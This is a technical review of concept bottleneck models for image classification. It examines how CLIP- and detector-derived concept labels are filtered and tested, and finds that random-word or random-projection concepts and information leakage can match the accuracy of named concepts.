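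After training, the projection filter computes the same similarity on validation images and drops any concept that scores below 0.45. The researchers chose this number by hand as a good indicator that a feature is interpretable. The requirement is modest, because 0.45 squared is about 0.20. At the cut-off, the best rescaled copy of CLIP's cubed scores therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the sum of squares of the feature's cubed scores. The filter kept the concept "four wheels" but dropped "a wheel".

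The last step uses GLM-SAGA to fit a sparse head with an elastic net penalty. The team set the penalty so that each class kept 25 to 35 nonzero weights. In the CIFAR-10 model, "four wheels" and "a steering wheel" have the largest weights for "automobile". Without the filters, the three largest weights belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", which only restate the class.

"Four wheels" is a better reason than "car", but the procedure doesn't check whether the feature with that label responds to four wheels. A car photographed from the side shows only two. A feature that responded to cars in general could have passed every filter and received the same large weight.

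### Accuracy and the length of the explanation

The table compares the label-free model with an ordinary dense head and with a sparse head fitted directly to the backbone. The label-free model and the sparse head both have 25 to 35 weights per class. Places365 is a set of scene photographs.

| Dataset | Concepts | Dense head | Sparse head | Label-free model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
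| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
| Birds | 211 | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

On ImageNet, the model loses 4.18 points relative to the dense head, and a sparse head on unnamed features already loses 1.78 of them. The label-free model beats the sparse head on three datasets. One likely reason is that its concept projection is dense. A class depends on about 30 concepts, but each concept draws on all the backbone's features through weights that nobody can interpret. The short list of concepts therefore explains how the concepts determine the class, but not how the backbone's features determine the concepts, which is the step where a label can go wrong.

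The published explanations show only the largest contributions. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) kept only the five largest weights for each species in the bird model, and 49.21% of the predictions changed. It also found that 23.10% of the top-five reasons were the absence of something, such as "NOT dark wingtips", so the low end of a concept's scale matters too. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) found that each ImageNet class uses only a few concepts, but the 1,000 classes together use about 4,238 of the 4,521 concepts in the version tested.

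### CLIP as both teacher and examiner

"Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models" describes the projection filter as a way to make sure that its concepts are truthful. The filter measures whether a feature reproduces CLIP's scores on images it was not trained on. This tests the projection, since it can reveal that a backbone lacks the information to imitate CLIP on a certain phrase, but it can't reveal that CLIP's scores are wrong. If CLIP gives a high "four wheels" score to every photograph of a car, a feature that copies this mistake exactly gets a perfect result.

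According to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, the bird model's filtered vocabulary includes "loud, rasping voice", "a loud, harsh cry" and "a Mohs hardness of 10". Srivastava and colleagues also found "loud music" and "location" among the concepts of label-free models. A photograph cannot show how loud a bird is, but CLIP still returns a score for the phrase, perhaps because certain species look like the birds that captions describe as noisy. The backbone can learn to predict that score, so the feature agrees with its target even though its label names something that no image contains.

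Oikarinen and colleagues tested the filters by training models with one switched off at a time. With all filters, the ImageNet model was 71.89% accurate. Without the projection filter, it was 71.88% accurate and had 82 more concepts. Switching off the length, class-name or presence filter changed accuracy by no more than 0.04 points. Only switching off the near-duplicate filter had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 70.90%, and the team suspected that the solver had struggled with the longer concept list. On CIFAR-10, the model with no filters was slightly more accurate than the filtered one, at 86.56% against 86.26%. The researchers had designed the filters for readability and expected them to lower accuracy slightly, but these results mean that the head works about as well with the concepts they considered unfaithful as without them.

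The one test with known answers is of the similarity function. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) had already used CLIP's table of scores to name existing neurons. They recorded how strongly a neuron responded to each probe image, compared these responses with every column of the table, and gave the neuron the phrase whose column matched best. To check the names, they used the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, each of which stands for a known class. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated this check for cos-cubed, with the 1,000 class names as the possible answers. SoftWPMI, the best of the functions in *CLIP-Dissect*, can't serve as a training objective because it is not differentiable.

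| Probe images | Plain cosine | Cos-cubed | SoftWPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 15.9% | 87.4% | 95.0% |
| Broden, a set of densely annotated images | 5.7% | 49.4% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.5% | 31.0% | 46.2% |

The 87.4% is good evidence that CLIP's scores can identify a neuron when the probe images show the relevant classes and the correct name is on the list. With CIFAR-100 images, which are tiny and show few of the ImageNet classes, the same function named fewer than a third of the neurons correctly. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the class names with 20,000 common English words, the average text similarity between SoftWPMI's label and the true class fell from 0.97 to 0.53, although part of this drop is unavoidable because many class names aren't common words.

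The test is also easier than what cos-cubed has to do in the label-free model. ImageNet classes are mostly whole objects, while many bottleneck concepts are parts, colours or materials. The neurons in the test also existed already, whereas the label-free model trains its features to score well on cos-cubed. A measure can be good at recognizing a neuron that detects lemons and still give a high score to a feature that was trained to raise that score but doesn't detect its concept. *CoSy* (2024), a method for evaluating neuron descriptions, notes that CLIP-Dissect has a related drawback because its descriptions come from CLIP, which is itself hard to interpret.

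Checking CLIP's concept scores independently requires annotations that don't come from CLIP. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared images of the same class with and without a given concept. Holding the class fixed matters because a "red head" score that is high for every picture of a woodpecker would look accurate across species but wouldn't show whether the bird in a particular picture has a red head. On three datasets, CLIP did not reliably separate the two groups. It failed 40–50% of the time, often giving the higher score to images that lacked the concept.

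*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compared CLIP with human annotations, using a logistic regression for each concept to convert CLIP's output to yes or no. Precision was 53% and recall 58% for the bird attributes, and 58% and 65% for attributes of celebrity faces. Both figures were lower still for synthetic shapes. The paper also trained a label-free model on the human-chosen bird attributes. It identified species about as well as a bottleneck trained on human annotations, with F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.68 and 0.69, but its concept scores were far worse. The size of that gap is uncertain because the reported area under the curve for concepts, 0.25, is well below the 0.5 that random scores would get, so it may partly reflect how the evaluation treated the scores.

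### What people thought of the labels

Oikarinen and colleagues also had people judge the labels, in a study added after publication. Three Mechanical Turk raters judged each of the ImageNet model's 4,505 concept features. Each rater saw the feature's label and the ten validation images that activated it most, and rated on a five-point scale whether the label matched the images. For comparison, the researchers also collected ratings for the 2,048 features of the original ResNet-50, using labels from CLIP-Dissect.

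The concept features averaged 3.91 and the ResNet features 3.65. Raters agreed or strongly agreed with the label in 76.4% of ratings for the concept features and 65.2% for the ResNet features. Four of the researchers then rated 100 features per model without knowing which model each came from. They were stricter but also rated the concept features higher, with an average of 3.66 compared with 3.30.

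These ratings are the paper's best evidence for its labels because they don't depend on how CLIP scores the images. Most labels describe what their features respond to most strongly. Still, raters disagreed with the label in 13.5% of the ratings, even though all these concepts had passed the filters. And because raters saw only the images that activated each feature most strongly, they could not catch labels that are too broad.

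In a second task, raters compared whole explanations. They saw the top five concepts from two models for the same image and chose the more reasonable list. Each comparison used 350 images that every model had classified correctly. Raters preferred the label-free model to the standard dense model in 64.2% of cases and to the standard sparse model in 65.2%. These figures rose to 74.4% and 78.8% when the researchers excluded any rater who had given an inconsistent answer.

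Some of this preference probably comes from how the phrases were made. GPT-3 wrote them by listing things associated with each class, so they will often sound right for a correctly classified image, whatever their features detect. However, raters gave relevance to the image as a reason 80% of the time, more often than relevance to the prediction. The lists shown to raters also left out every "NOT" concept, so raters didn't see the least informative part of the real explanations.

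To the researchers' surprise, raters liked the label-free model about as much with a dense head as with a sparse one. The researchers suggest that the two versions often have similar top-five lists, even though five concepts account for 60–70% of a sparse decision and only a few percent of a dense one. A rater who sees only the five phrases can't see that difference.

### Errors and weight edits

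Oikarinen and colleagues sorted their ImageNet model's mistakes into four types. In some cases, the dataset's class label is wrong or ambiguous. In others, the bottleneck lacks a concept it needs, for instance to separate two species of snake whose markings are hard to describe in words. A concept score can also fail to match the image, as when "a hat" was active on the image of a strainer. Finally, the scores can all look right while a weight in the head leads to the wrong class.

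They gave no counts, so it is unclear how many mistakes come from false concept scores. These mistakes are also the hardest to repair, because the network below the bottleneck is mostly a black box and a person can do little more than overwrite the score on one image at a time. The team therefore focused on wrong weights, which they could edit directly.

One such image showed a hamper that the model had classified as a shopping basket. Its most active concepts included "a basket", "made of rope or string" and "a fishing net". After looking into the difference, the researchers decided that hampers are more often woven, so they raised the weight from "made of rope or string" to "hamper" and lowered its weight to "shopping basket" by the same amount,

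Δw = (Δa + b) / (2s).

Here Δa is the wrong class's lead, b is the desired lead for the correct class after the change, and s is the concept's score on this image. The formula divides by 2 because both weights change. If the wrong class leads by 0.6, the desired lead is 0.4 and the score is 2.5, then each weight changes by (0.6 + 0.4) / (2 × 2.5) = 0.2.

The researchers made five edits of this kind, changing ten weights out of 4.5 million. Together the edits corrected 38 validation predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 71.98% to 72.02%, and accuracy on the 500 validation images of the ten classes involved rose by 4.2 points. The researchers describe these as the beneficial edits they found in a quick search, so a typical edit may help less.

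The edits show that the labels are good enough to guide a person to a useful weight, but they are weaker evidence that the labels are true. The hamper edit would work with any feature that is more active on hampers than on shopping baskets, including one that responds to wicker, to a certain shape or to laundry rooms. Someone who trusted the label could wrongly expect the edit to help with a hamper made of rope.

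The researchers say the method works best where CLIP does, and for specialised fields such as medicine they recommend a bottleneck trained on expert annotations if these exist. They also warn that GPT-3 can miss important concepts. When they generated the ImageNet concepts a second time, accuracy hardly changed (71.89%), but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could be quite different. The same photograph can therefore get two plausible explanations based on different concept lists.

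### What later designs changed

Recent papers still use parts of the method. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) builds on a modified version that uses GPT-3 prompts and CLIP scores, and *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains its concept layer to match CLIP using cos-cubed similarity.

Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, dropped the projection. They used the same lists of concepts but passed CLIP's scores straight to the linear layer, with a gate that switches each concept on or off for each image. For one ImageNet photograph, the gate left about 217 of 4,505 concepts on. Dropping the projection removes the errors it makes when imitating CLIP, but CLIP's own errors remain. The gate learns from the class labels, so "on" means that a concept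 is useful for classification, not necessarily that it is visible in the image. Panousis and colleagues acknowledge that if CLIP gives a visible concept a score of zero, the gate cannot bring it back.

Srivastava and colleagues, including one of the original label-free researchers, replaced the CLIP scores with Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws a box around anything in an image that fits a given phrase. Each image then has a yes-or-no label for each concept, and the method drops any concept that has no box in any image. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes its image labels from another detector, OWLv2.

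A box is easier to check than a similarity score because a person can see what is inside it. Srivastava and colleagues compared their boxes with the human bird annotations and found that the detector caught 97% of the annotated attributes (recall), but only 72% of its positive labels were correct (precision). They also remeasured the older model at equal sparsity and found it less accurate than theirs. However, their detector searches each image only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class, so the concept labels contain information about the class. If "orange legs" is not on the list for a species, a bird of that species with bright orange legs gets the label "absent". The detector also left some impossible concepts in the filtered bird vocabulary, including "loud, rasping voice" and "a trackpad or mouse".

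Schrodi and colleagues objected to choosing the words first, because the backbone may not represent the concepts on a list from GPT-3. They instead broke the backbone's activations down into recurring directions and named them afterwards. Their gate lets through about 21 of 3,000 concepts per ImageNet image. They also tested a few concepts by altering the image. When they removed the blade from a photograph of a chainsaw, the activation for the blade concept fell. This example was selected, but it tests a concept against the image without using CLIP.

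*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) returns to human annotation for a small part of the data. Its model places each image in the vector space of CLIP or a similar network and estimates the image's concepts from annotated images nearby, using a statistical method called a Gaussian process. The method assumes that the overall layout of that space is more reliable than any single image-text score. With annotations for as little as 1% of the images, the model predicted concepts more accurately than bottlenecks that depend on a vision-language model alone. It also estimates the uncertainty of each concept prediction, which helps people choose which concepts to annotate next.

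## Bottlenecks whose concepts are random words

Switching off the label-free model's filters hardly changed its accuracy, so the concept phrases may not affect accuracy at all. A researcher can test this by replacing each phrase with random words, or each trained concept score with a random weighted sum of the backbone's features, then refitting the head and comparing the accuracy. If random words such as "bird pizza" work as well as "orange legs", the original model's accuracy is no evidence that its scores track orange legs.

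### Random words in place of attributes

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, ran this test on the bird photographs. Their model scores each image against K phrases by the cosine similarity of CLIP's image and text vectors, and a dense linear head predicts the species from these scores. They compared attributes written by GPT-3 with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the random words did as well as the attributes. Cutting the list to 256 did little harm, but with 64 phrases the random words' accuracy fell sharply.

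Yan and colleagues also tried phrases made of one to three random colours and the word "wings". These did worse than random words when the list was long and better when it was short. They suggest a geometric explanation. CLIP's vectors for unrelated words are nearly perpendicular, so a few hundred of them together capture almost everything in an image vector. The vectors for "red wings" and "yellow wings" point in similar directions, so a long list of such phrases still misses much of it. In a short list, though, phrases about wings are more useful than random words for telling birds apart.

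Two other results from Yan and colleagues suggest that the wording matters less than it seems. Their method for choosing 32 good attributes reached 60.27% accuracy on birds with a pool that GPT-3 wrote for those species, and 60.41% with a pool written for the classes of ImageNet, only some of which are birds. With the same 312 human-chosen attributes, CLIP's scores gave 52.60% accuracy, while people's yes-or-no annotations gave 47.38%. Yan and colleagues put this gap down to noise in the human annotations, which is surely part of the reason, but a graded CLIP score can also carry information about the species that a correct yes or no would leave out.

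Roth and colleagues published a related result the same year. According to Srivastava and colleagues' summary, random words and characters gave CLIP about the same accuracy in zero-shot classification, where CLIP compares an image with text without a fitted head. This result needs a different explanation because the text still includes the class name, which can account for most of the accuracy.

### Why random scores are enough

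When there is a head to fit, a short piece of algebra explains the result. Suppose a backbone has d features, but its activations a always lie in a subspace with only m dimensions. Then a = Uz, where U is a fixed matrix and z is a list of m numbers. Now take K random scores, s = Pa, where P is a K × d matrix of random numbers. Substituting gives

s = PUz = Mz, with M = PU.

If K is at least m, the columns of M are linearly independent with probability 1. There is then a matrix M⁺, the pseudoinverse, that undoes M, so z = M⁺s and a = UM⁺s. The original head's logit becomes

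w·a + b = w·(UM⁺s) + b,

which is just another weighted sum of the scores plus a constant. A linear head on K meaningless scores can therefore reproduce every logit of the original classifier exactly. Schmalwasser and colleagues give a proof along these lines.

Take m = 2, so that two numbers, u and v, determine all the backbone's features. Three random directions give three scores, to which someone has attached random words:

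- pizza = u + 2v
- ladder = 3u − v
- violin = −2u + v

Suppose the original lemon logit is 2u + v. A new head can compute it as (5 × pizza + 3 × ladder) / 7 or as 4 × ladder + 5 × violin. On a photograph with u = 2 and v = 1, the pizza, ladder and violin scores are 4, 5 and −3, so both versions give the original logit of 5. In the first version's explanation, "pizza" contributes 2.86 and "ladder" 2.14, while in the second's, "ladder" contributes 20 and "violin" −15. Both explanations are arithmetically correct, but a reader learns nothing about lemons from either. An elastic net would select the first version because its weights are smaller.

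The proof assumes that the activations lie exactly in the subspace, that the original head is linear, and that the new head can use as many scores as it needs. If the scores pass through a nonlinear function such as tanh, the head must first invert it. Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about random projections. It implies that the number of random scores needed to roughly preserve the distances between activations grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with d. Recovering the original predictions may then require a nonlinear head.

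Srivastava and colleagues proved a result that needs no subspace. For K random scores, with K less than d, the best linear head on the scores approximates any logit w·a + b with an expected squared error of at most

λ(1 − K/d)‖w‖²,

where λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line as K grows and reaches zero when there are as many scores as features. A bottleneck with thousands of concepts is often past that point. The label-free ImageNet model, for example, has 4,505 concepts on top of 2,048 features.

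### Random projections against published bottlenecks

Midavaine and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier type of bottleneck in 2024 and found that random concepts performed well there too. In June 2026, Schmalwasser and colleagues extended the comparison to several published designs. They drew the weights of a concept projection from a normal distribution, scaled each row to length one and froze the weights, so training could change only the head. On CIFAR-100, with CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone, they compared these projections with trained ones whose concepts came from annotated images, ConceptNet or a GPT model. The comparison included label-free models and the detector-based models of Srivastava and colleagues.

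The published bottlenecks only marginally outperformed random projections with the same number of scores. As the number of random scores increased, accuracy approached that of the network with no bottleneck. The researchers also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the backbone's activations from the random scores, and its error fell steadily over the same range, as expected from the algebra. They found the same pattern on bird images, CIFAR-10 and synthetic images.

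These results do not prove that the trained scores are meaningless. A bottleneck with accurate concepts and one with random scores can reach the same accuracy, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. The comparison also matches the bottlenecks by their total number of scores, not by how many each class uses. A defender of sparse heads could reply that reconstruction usually needs many scores at once, which a sparse head doesn't have.

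### Limiting the number of concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues made that argument and built a measure on it, the number of effective concepts (NEC). For a head with C classes, K concepts and weights W,

NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0],

where i runs over the classes, j runs over the concepts, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. NEC is therefore the average number of nonzero weights per class. A dense head has an NEC equal to its total number of concepts, however few of them matter in practice.

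In the example above, a head with an NEC of 1 has to replace 2u + v with a multiple of a single score. If u and v vary equally and independently, the best choice is "pizza", which has a correlation of 0.8 with the original logit. A tight limit therefore damages the reconstruction, but the damage shrinks as the pool of random scores grows. With hundreds of random directions in the plane, one is almost certain to be very close to the direction of 2u + v. With more dimensions, finding a close match takes far more directions, so a limit on NEC is more effective.

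In Srivastava and colleagues' own model, VLG-CBM, a concept counts as present if the Grounding DINO detector draws a box for it with a confidence above 0.15. The concept projection learns to predict these yes-or-no labels. Some of its training images are extra crops of a single box, labeled with only that box's concept. GLM-SAGA then fits the sparse head. To reach an exact NEC, the researchers take the head on the regularization path whose NEC is closest to the target and delete its smallest weights.

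They compared this model with the label-free model and with random projections, at an NEC of 5 and on average over six NEC levels from 5 to 30.

| Images and backbone | Random: NEC 5 | Random: average | Label-free: NEC 5 | Label-free: average | VLG-CBM: NEC 5 | VLG-CBM: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52% | 47.21% | 56.52% | 62.24% | 65.73% | 66.48% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 61.97% | 60.30% | 67.92% | 73.15% | 73.98% |
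| Birds, CLIP | 25.37% | 40.13% | 31.35% | 52.70% | 60.38% | 66.03% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 trained on birds | 68.91% | 73.44% | 53.51% | 69.11% | 75.79% | 75.82% |

The first three rows support the argument, since the random projections fall well behind at an NEC of 5. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that accuracy at this level reflects the useful meaning in the concept scores. The last row doesn't fit, because random projections there lose less than five points relative to their own average, come within seven points of VLG-CBM and beat the label-free model by more than 15. One likely reason is that this backbone had already learned to separate the same 200 species, so even a few random directions through its features carry a lot of information about the species. The random baseline also had 512 scores, as many as the backbone has features.

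A low NEC also has a benefit that doesn't depend on leakage. When the researchers kept only the five largest weights for each species, 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, compared with nearly half for the label-free model with no limit on NEC. A list of five concepts therefore covers almost all of VLG-CBM's calculation, whatever the concepts mean.

### One nonsense phrase per species

VLG-CBM's accuracy on birds is almost the same at an NEC of 5 as at higher values. Srivastava and colleagues present this as a strength. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, suspected leakage, because a model that really depends on visible attributes should lose accuracy when limited to one or two of them.

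They measured sparsity with the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which counts the concepts that matter to a decision and not the weights in the head. Let uₖ be the size of concept k's contribution to a class on one image, that is, its score times its weight, with any minus sign dropped. Sort the contributions from largest to smallest as u₍₁₎, u₍₂₎ and so on. For a chosen share τ,

NCC is the average, over all images and classes, of the smallest n for which u₍₁₎ + … + u₍ₙ₎ ≥ τ · (u₁ + … + u_K).

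De Santis and colleagues set τ to 0.95. Suppose the class "pineapple" has 12 nonzero weights, some useful for peeled fruit and others for plants in a field. On one photograph, the three largest contributions are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.7, and the other nine add up to 0.1. The top three sum to 3.9, which is more than 95% of the 4.0 total. This decision therefore counts as 3 in the NCC average, while the class counts as 12 in the NEC average. The difference is greatest with few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 limits the whole model to at most 15 concepts, but NCC sets no such limit. With τ set to 1, the two measures agree unless a score is exactly zero.

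They replaced every concept in VLG-CBM's bird model with "bird" followed by a random word of three to eight letters, such as "bird pizza". The prefix made the detector more likely to find something. They left the number of concepts, their assignment to species and the original code unchanged. With these phrases, the model came close to the unrestricted network's accuracy of 76.67% at an NCC of about 1.5, which means it needed only one or two nonsense phrases to identify a bird.

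This happens because the detector searches each photograph only for the concepts listed for its species. Suppose "bird pizza" is listed only for crows. The detector looks for it only in pictures of crows, and the confidence threshold is so low that it draws a box in many of them. Every picture of another species gets the label "absent" without a search. A feature trained on these labels learns to detect crows, and the head needs only one weight to use it.

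De Santis and colleagues then removed the flaw by searching every image for every concept, which they call class-agnostic annotation. Accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts, and again depended on how many concepts the model could use. The change removed the most dramatic part of the effect, but the choice of words still mattered little. Real concepts beat random ones only slightly at low NCC, and both were far above the 0.5% expected from guessing. Their own bottleneck, built from a sparse autoencoder, beat its random-word version at low NCC but not at an NCC of about 10 or more.

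The corrected VLG-CBM also shows that a model can be much more accurate on species than on concepts. At an NCC of 5, it identified 69.12% of the birds, but its concept scores had an average area under the curve of only 62.03% (chance is 50%) when compared with the detector's own labels on test images. Inconsistent labels may account for some of that gap, since nobody checked them against human judgement. For a photograph of a great grey shrike, the main concepts behind the model's prediction included "NOT red shoulders" and "NOT large black spider".

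Fixing the labels is also slow. De Santis and colleagues estimated that searching every ImageNet image for every concept would take about 300 days on one GPU, so designers have a practical reason to keep the flawed shortcut.

Sparsity prevents only one kind of leakage. A head with five weights per class cannot rebuild a logit by combining hundreds of scores that are almost useless individually. But it can still use a score that already encodes the class, and the fewer weights it has, the more useful such a score becomes. It can also select the few random directions that happen to separate the classes well. Neither NEC nor NCC depends on the text of the labels.

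### Measuring leakage

If the true concepts are known, it is possible to measure leakage itself. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as the information that the predicted scores ĉ give about the class y once the true concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is the uncertainty that remains about the class. To estimate the two terms, they train one classifier on the true concepts alone and another on the true concepts plus the predicted scores, then compare the average probability each gives to the correct class. If adding the predicted scores raises that probability, the scores contain information about the class that the true concepts do not.

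Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on synthetic data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the scores. The estimate moved in the right direction in nearly all settings, but it depended on the type of classifier and was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable classifier.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead compare each predicted concept with the true one, and separately score the excess information about the class (concepts-task leakage) and about other concepts (interconcept leakage). In one demonstration, the answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. When they trained the whole model jointly and gave the concept labels little weight, the model's prediction for the first concept came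 to resemble the answer more than the concept. The two leakage scores predicted well how much different models benefit when a person corrects their concepts, and outperformed older measures.

The two teams' definitions can give different results. For example, there might be four equally common bird species: one large and yellow, one small and yellow, one large and not yellow, and one small and not yellow. A feature labelled "yellow" actually tracks size. True yellowness gives one bit of information about the species, and so does the feature, so there is no excess by Parisini and colleagues' comparison. But for someone who already knows the bird's colour, the feature determines which of the two remaining species it is, so Makonnen and colleagues' measure is one bit of leakage. If "large" is added to the list of true concepts, colour and size together identify the species and the feature adds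 no information, so this measure also falls to zero even though the label "yellow" is still wrong.

In real measurements, too, the scores did not track concept accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues applied Makonnen and colleagues' measure to four concept projections on synthetic images with known concepts. It gave 0.0040 both for the projection that made no concept errors and for the one with the largest error, 0.50, and slightly higher values for the other two. They also used NICC, a leakage score that Schoen and colleagues introduced in 2025 and that depends on the head as well as the projection. A lower NICC is supposed to be better, but the projection without errors had the highest value, 0.56, while the others ranged from 0.41 to 0.49.

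These measures also need the true concepts, which designs such as the label-free model are meant to avoid collecting. Rounding every score to yes or no is a simpler precaution. Parisini and colleagues argue that a bottleneck with rounded scores cannot leak information if its concepts are trained separately from the task. That is reasonable when the annotations describe the images, but it fails for labels like VLG-CBM's, because a "bird pizza" score that rounds to "yes" only for crows still identifies the crow.

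### When the concept list is incomplete

Some researchers don't regard leakage as a fault, as the title *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicates. If a list of concepts leaves out something the task requires, a model restricted to that list will make mistakes that extra information in the scores can prevent. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed concept embedding models in 2022 with capacity for this extra information.

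A concept embedding model predicts two vectors for each concept, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent, along with a probability p that it is present. The head receives the mixture

p · (vector for present) + (1 − p) · (vector for absent).

A person can still correct the concept by setting p to 1 or 0, and training includes random corrections like this so that the model learns to respond to them. But each vector has many entries, so it can encode much more about the image than whether the concept is there. These models often match the accuracy of networks with no bottleneck.

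Parisini and colleagues accept that the extra information is the main reason these models perform so well, but object that it can give a user's corrections unintended effects. They imagine a model that recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in its score for grade, its recommendations may improve. But a doctor who corrects the grade will also change or erase the information about spread, and the recommendation could shift for a reason unrelated to grade.

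The defence is therefore convincing for accuracy but much weaker for a sparse head, where people are supposed to read and edit the scores. De Santis and colleagues note that several designs add an openly uninterpretable part to the bottleneck to recover lost accuracy. If the head adds that part's contribution to the logit separately, the biopsy model's output could show 1.2 from "high grade" and 2.5 from "unnamed", and the doctor would know that most of the recommendation came from something the concept list doesn't describe. This works only if the named scores don't leak too, and a separate channel alone doesn't prevent that.

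## Concept labels checked against known shapes and colours

Concept scores are easiest to check on computer-generated pictures, because the program that draws a red striped square records its colour, texture and shape. In June 2026, Schmalwasser and colleagues used such pictures to test the concept projections of several published designs. With every design, a head could classify the pictures almost perfectly, even when the concept scores were badly wrong.

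Nicolson, Schut and colleagues created the Elements dataset in *Explaining Explainability* (2024) to compare explanations with a known truth. In its simple version, every object has one of three colours (red, green or blue), one of four shapes (square, circle, triangle or plus) and one of three textures (spots, stripes or solid). That makes ten concepts and 36 kinds of object.

### Concept directions from separate image sets

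Half of the experiment concerns post-hoc concept bottlenecks, which Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed so that any trained network could become a bottleneck without new annotations of its training images. For each concept, they took 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without. In most of their experiments, these images came from a separate dataset. They passed the images through the backbone f and fitted a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector v at right angles to the classifier's boundary is the direction for that concept, and a new image x gets the concept score

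s = (f(x) · v) / ‖v‖².

An elastic-net head then predicts the class from these scores. Eight concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", were nearly enough to tell harmless skin lesions from malignant ones, with an area under the curve of 0.947 compared with 0.963 for the original network. On CIFAR-100, however, using 170 everyday concepts reduced accuracy from 70.1% to 52.0%. Where annotated images are missing, the method can use CLIP's text vector for a phrase as the direction, which raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 60.0%.

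The best evidence for the labels in that paper comes from a study with 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP-based bottlenecks on photographs in which a class always appeared with an unrelated object, such as keyboards with a cat, and tested them on photographs without that object. Participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and deleted the ones that made no sense to them. Accuracy on that class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. The names must therefore have described the directions with some accuracy, at least for things as distinct as a cat.

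Koh and colleagues found in 2020 that linear probes on an ordinary network recover concepts less accurately than a bottleneck trained on those concepts. In one comparison, the average correlation with the true values was 0.72 for probes and 0.84 for bottlenecks. Even when every concept image is annotated correctly, a direction can also respond to things other than the concept it is named for. When Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of the Elements dataset in which only triangles could be red, the direction for "red" also responded to triangles. In a network trained on ImageNet, the direction for "sidewalk" resembled the one for "hedge" because many of the example hedges stood beside a path or road.

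### Refitted heads and oracle heads

Schmalwasser and colleagues first trained a small network to recognise the objects in pictures of several objects. They then used it as the frozen backbone for bottlenecks with an easier task, classifying pictures of a single object into the 36 kinds. They call a projection faithful if it minimises concept error on the task's images. A projection can therefore be unfaithful because it was learned from different images or from wrong labels, and they tested each case separately.

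The post-hoc models differed only in their images, which were always labelled correctly. The other four all used images from the task, so only their labels varied. One learned from the true labels after the researchers flipped a random 25% of them. Two used the label-free pipeline, one with surrogate labels from CLIP and the other with surrogate labels from DINOv3, a newer image model that can also compare images with text. The last was VLG-CBM, which used labels from the Grounding DINO detector.

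Each model then got two heads. The refitted head learned its weights from the concept scores that the model produced. The oracle head used the correct rule for mapping true concepts to classes, so its score for "red striped square" depended only on the concept scores for "red", "stripes" and "square".

| Training images and labels | Accuracy on its own kind of training data | Concept accuracy on the task | Refitted head | Oracle head | Cosine with reference direction |
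|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% | 0.97 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% | 0.57 |
| Out-of-domain images, such as abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% | 0.47 |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped at random | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% | 0.02 |
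| Task images, CLIP labels | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% | 0.05 |
| Task images, DINOv3 labels | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% | 0.05 |
| Task images, Grounding DINO labels | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% | 0.02 |

The refitted heads all score 99% or 100%, so their accuracy doesn't show whether the concept labels are correct. Refitting hides labelling errors because the weights adapt to whatever the scores actually measure, as with the swapped colour labels for lemons and oranges. The oracle head can't adapt, and with Grounding DINO's labels it barely beats random guessing among 36 classes, which would be right 2.8% of the time.

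The model trained on out-of-domain images is the most worrying for anyone building a post-hoc bottleneck. Its designer would normally see only the 98% concept accuracy on images like those in the concept set and the 100% class accuracy on the task, but the oracle head gets just 21%.

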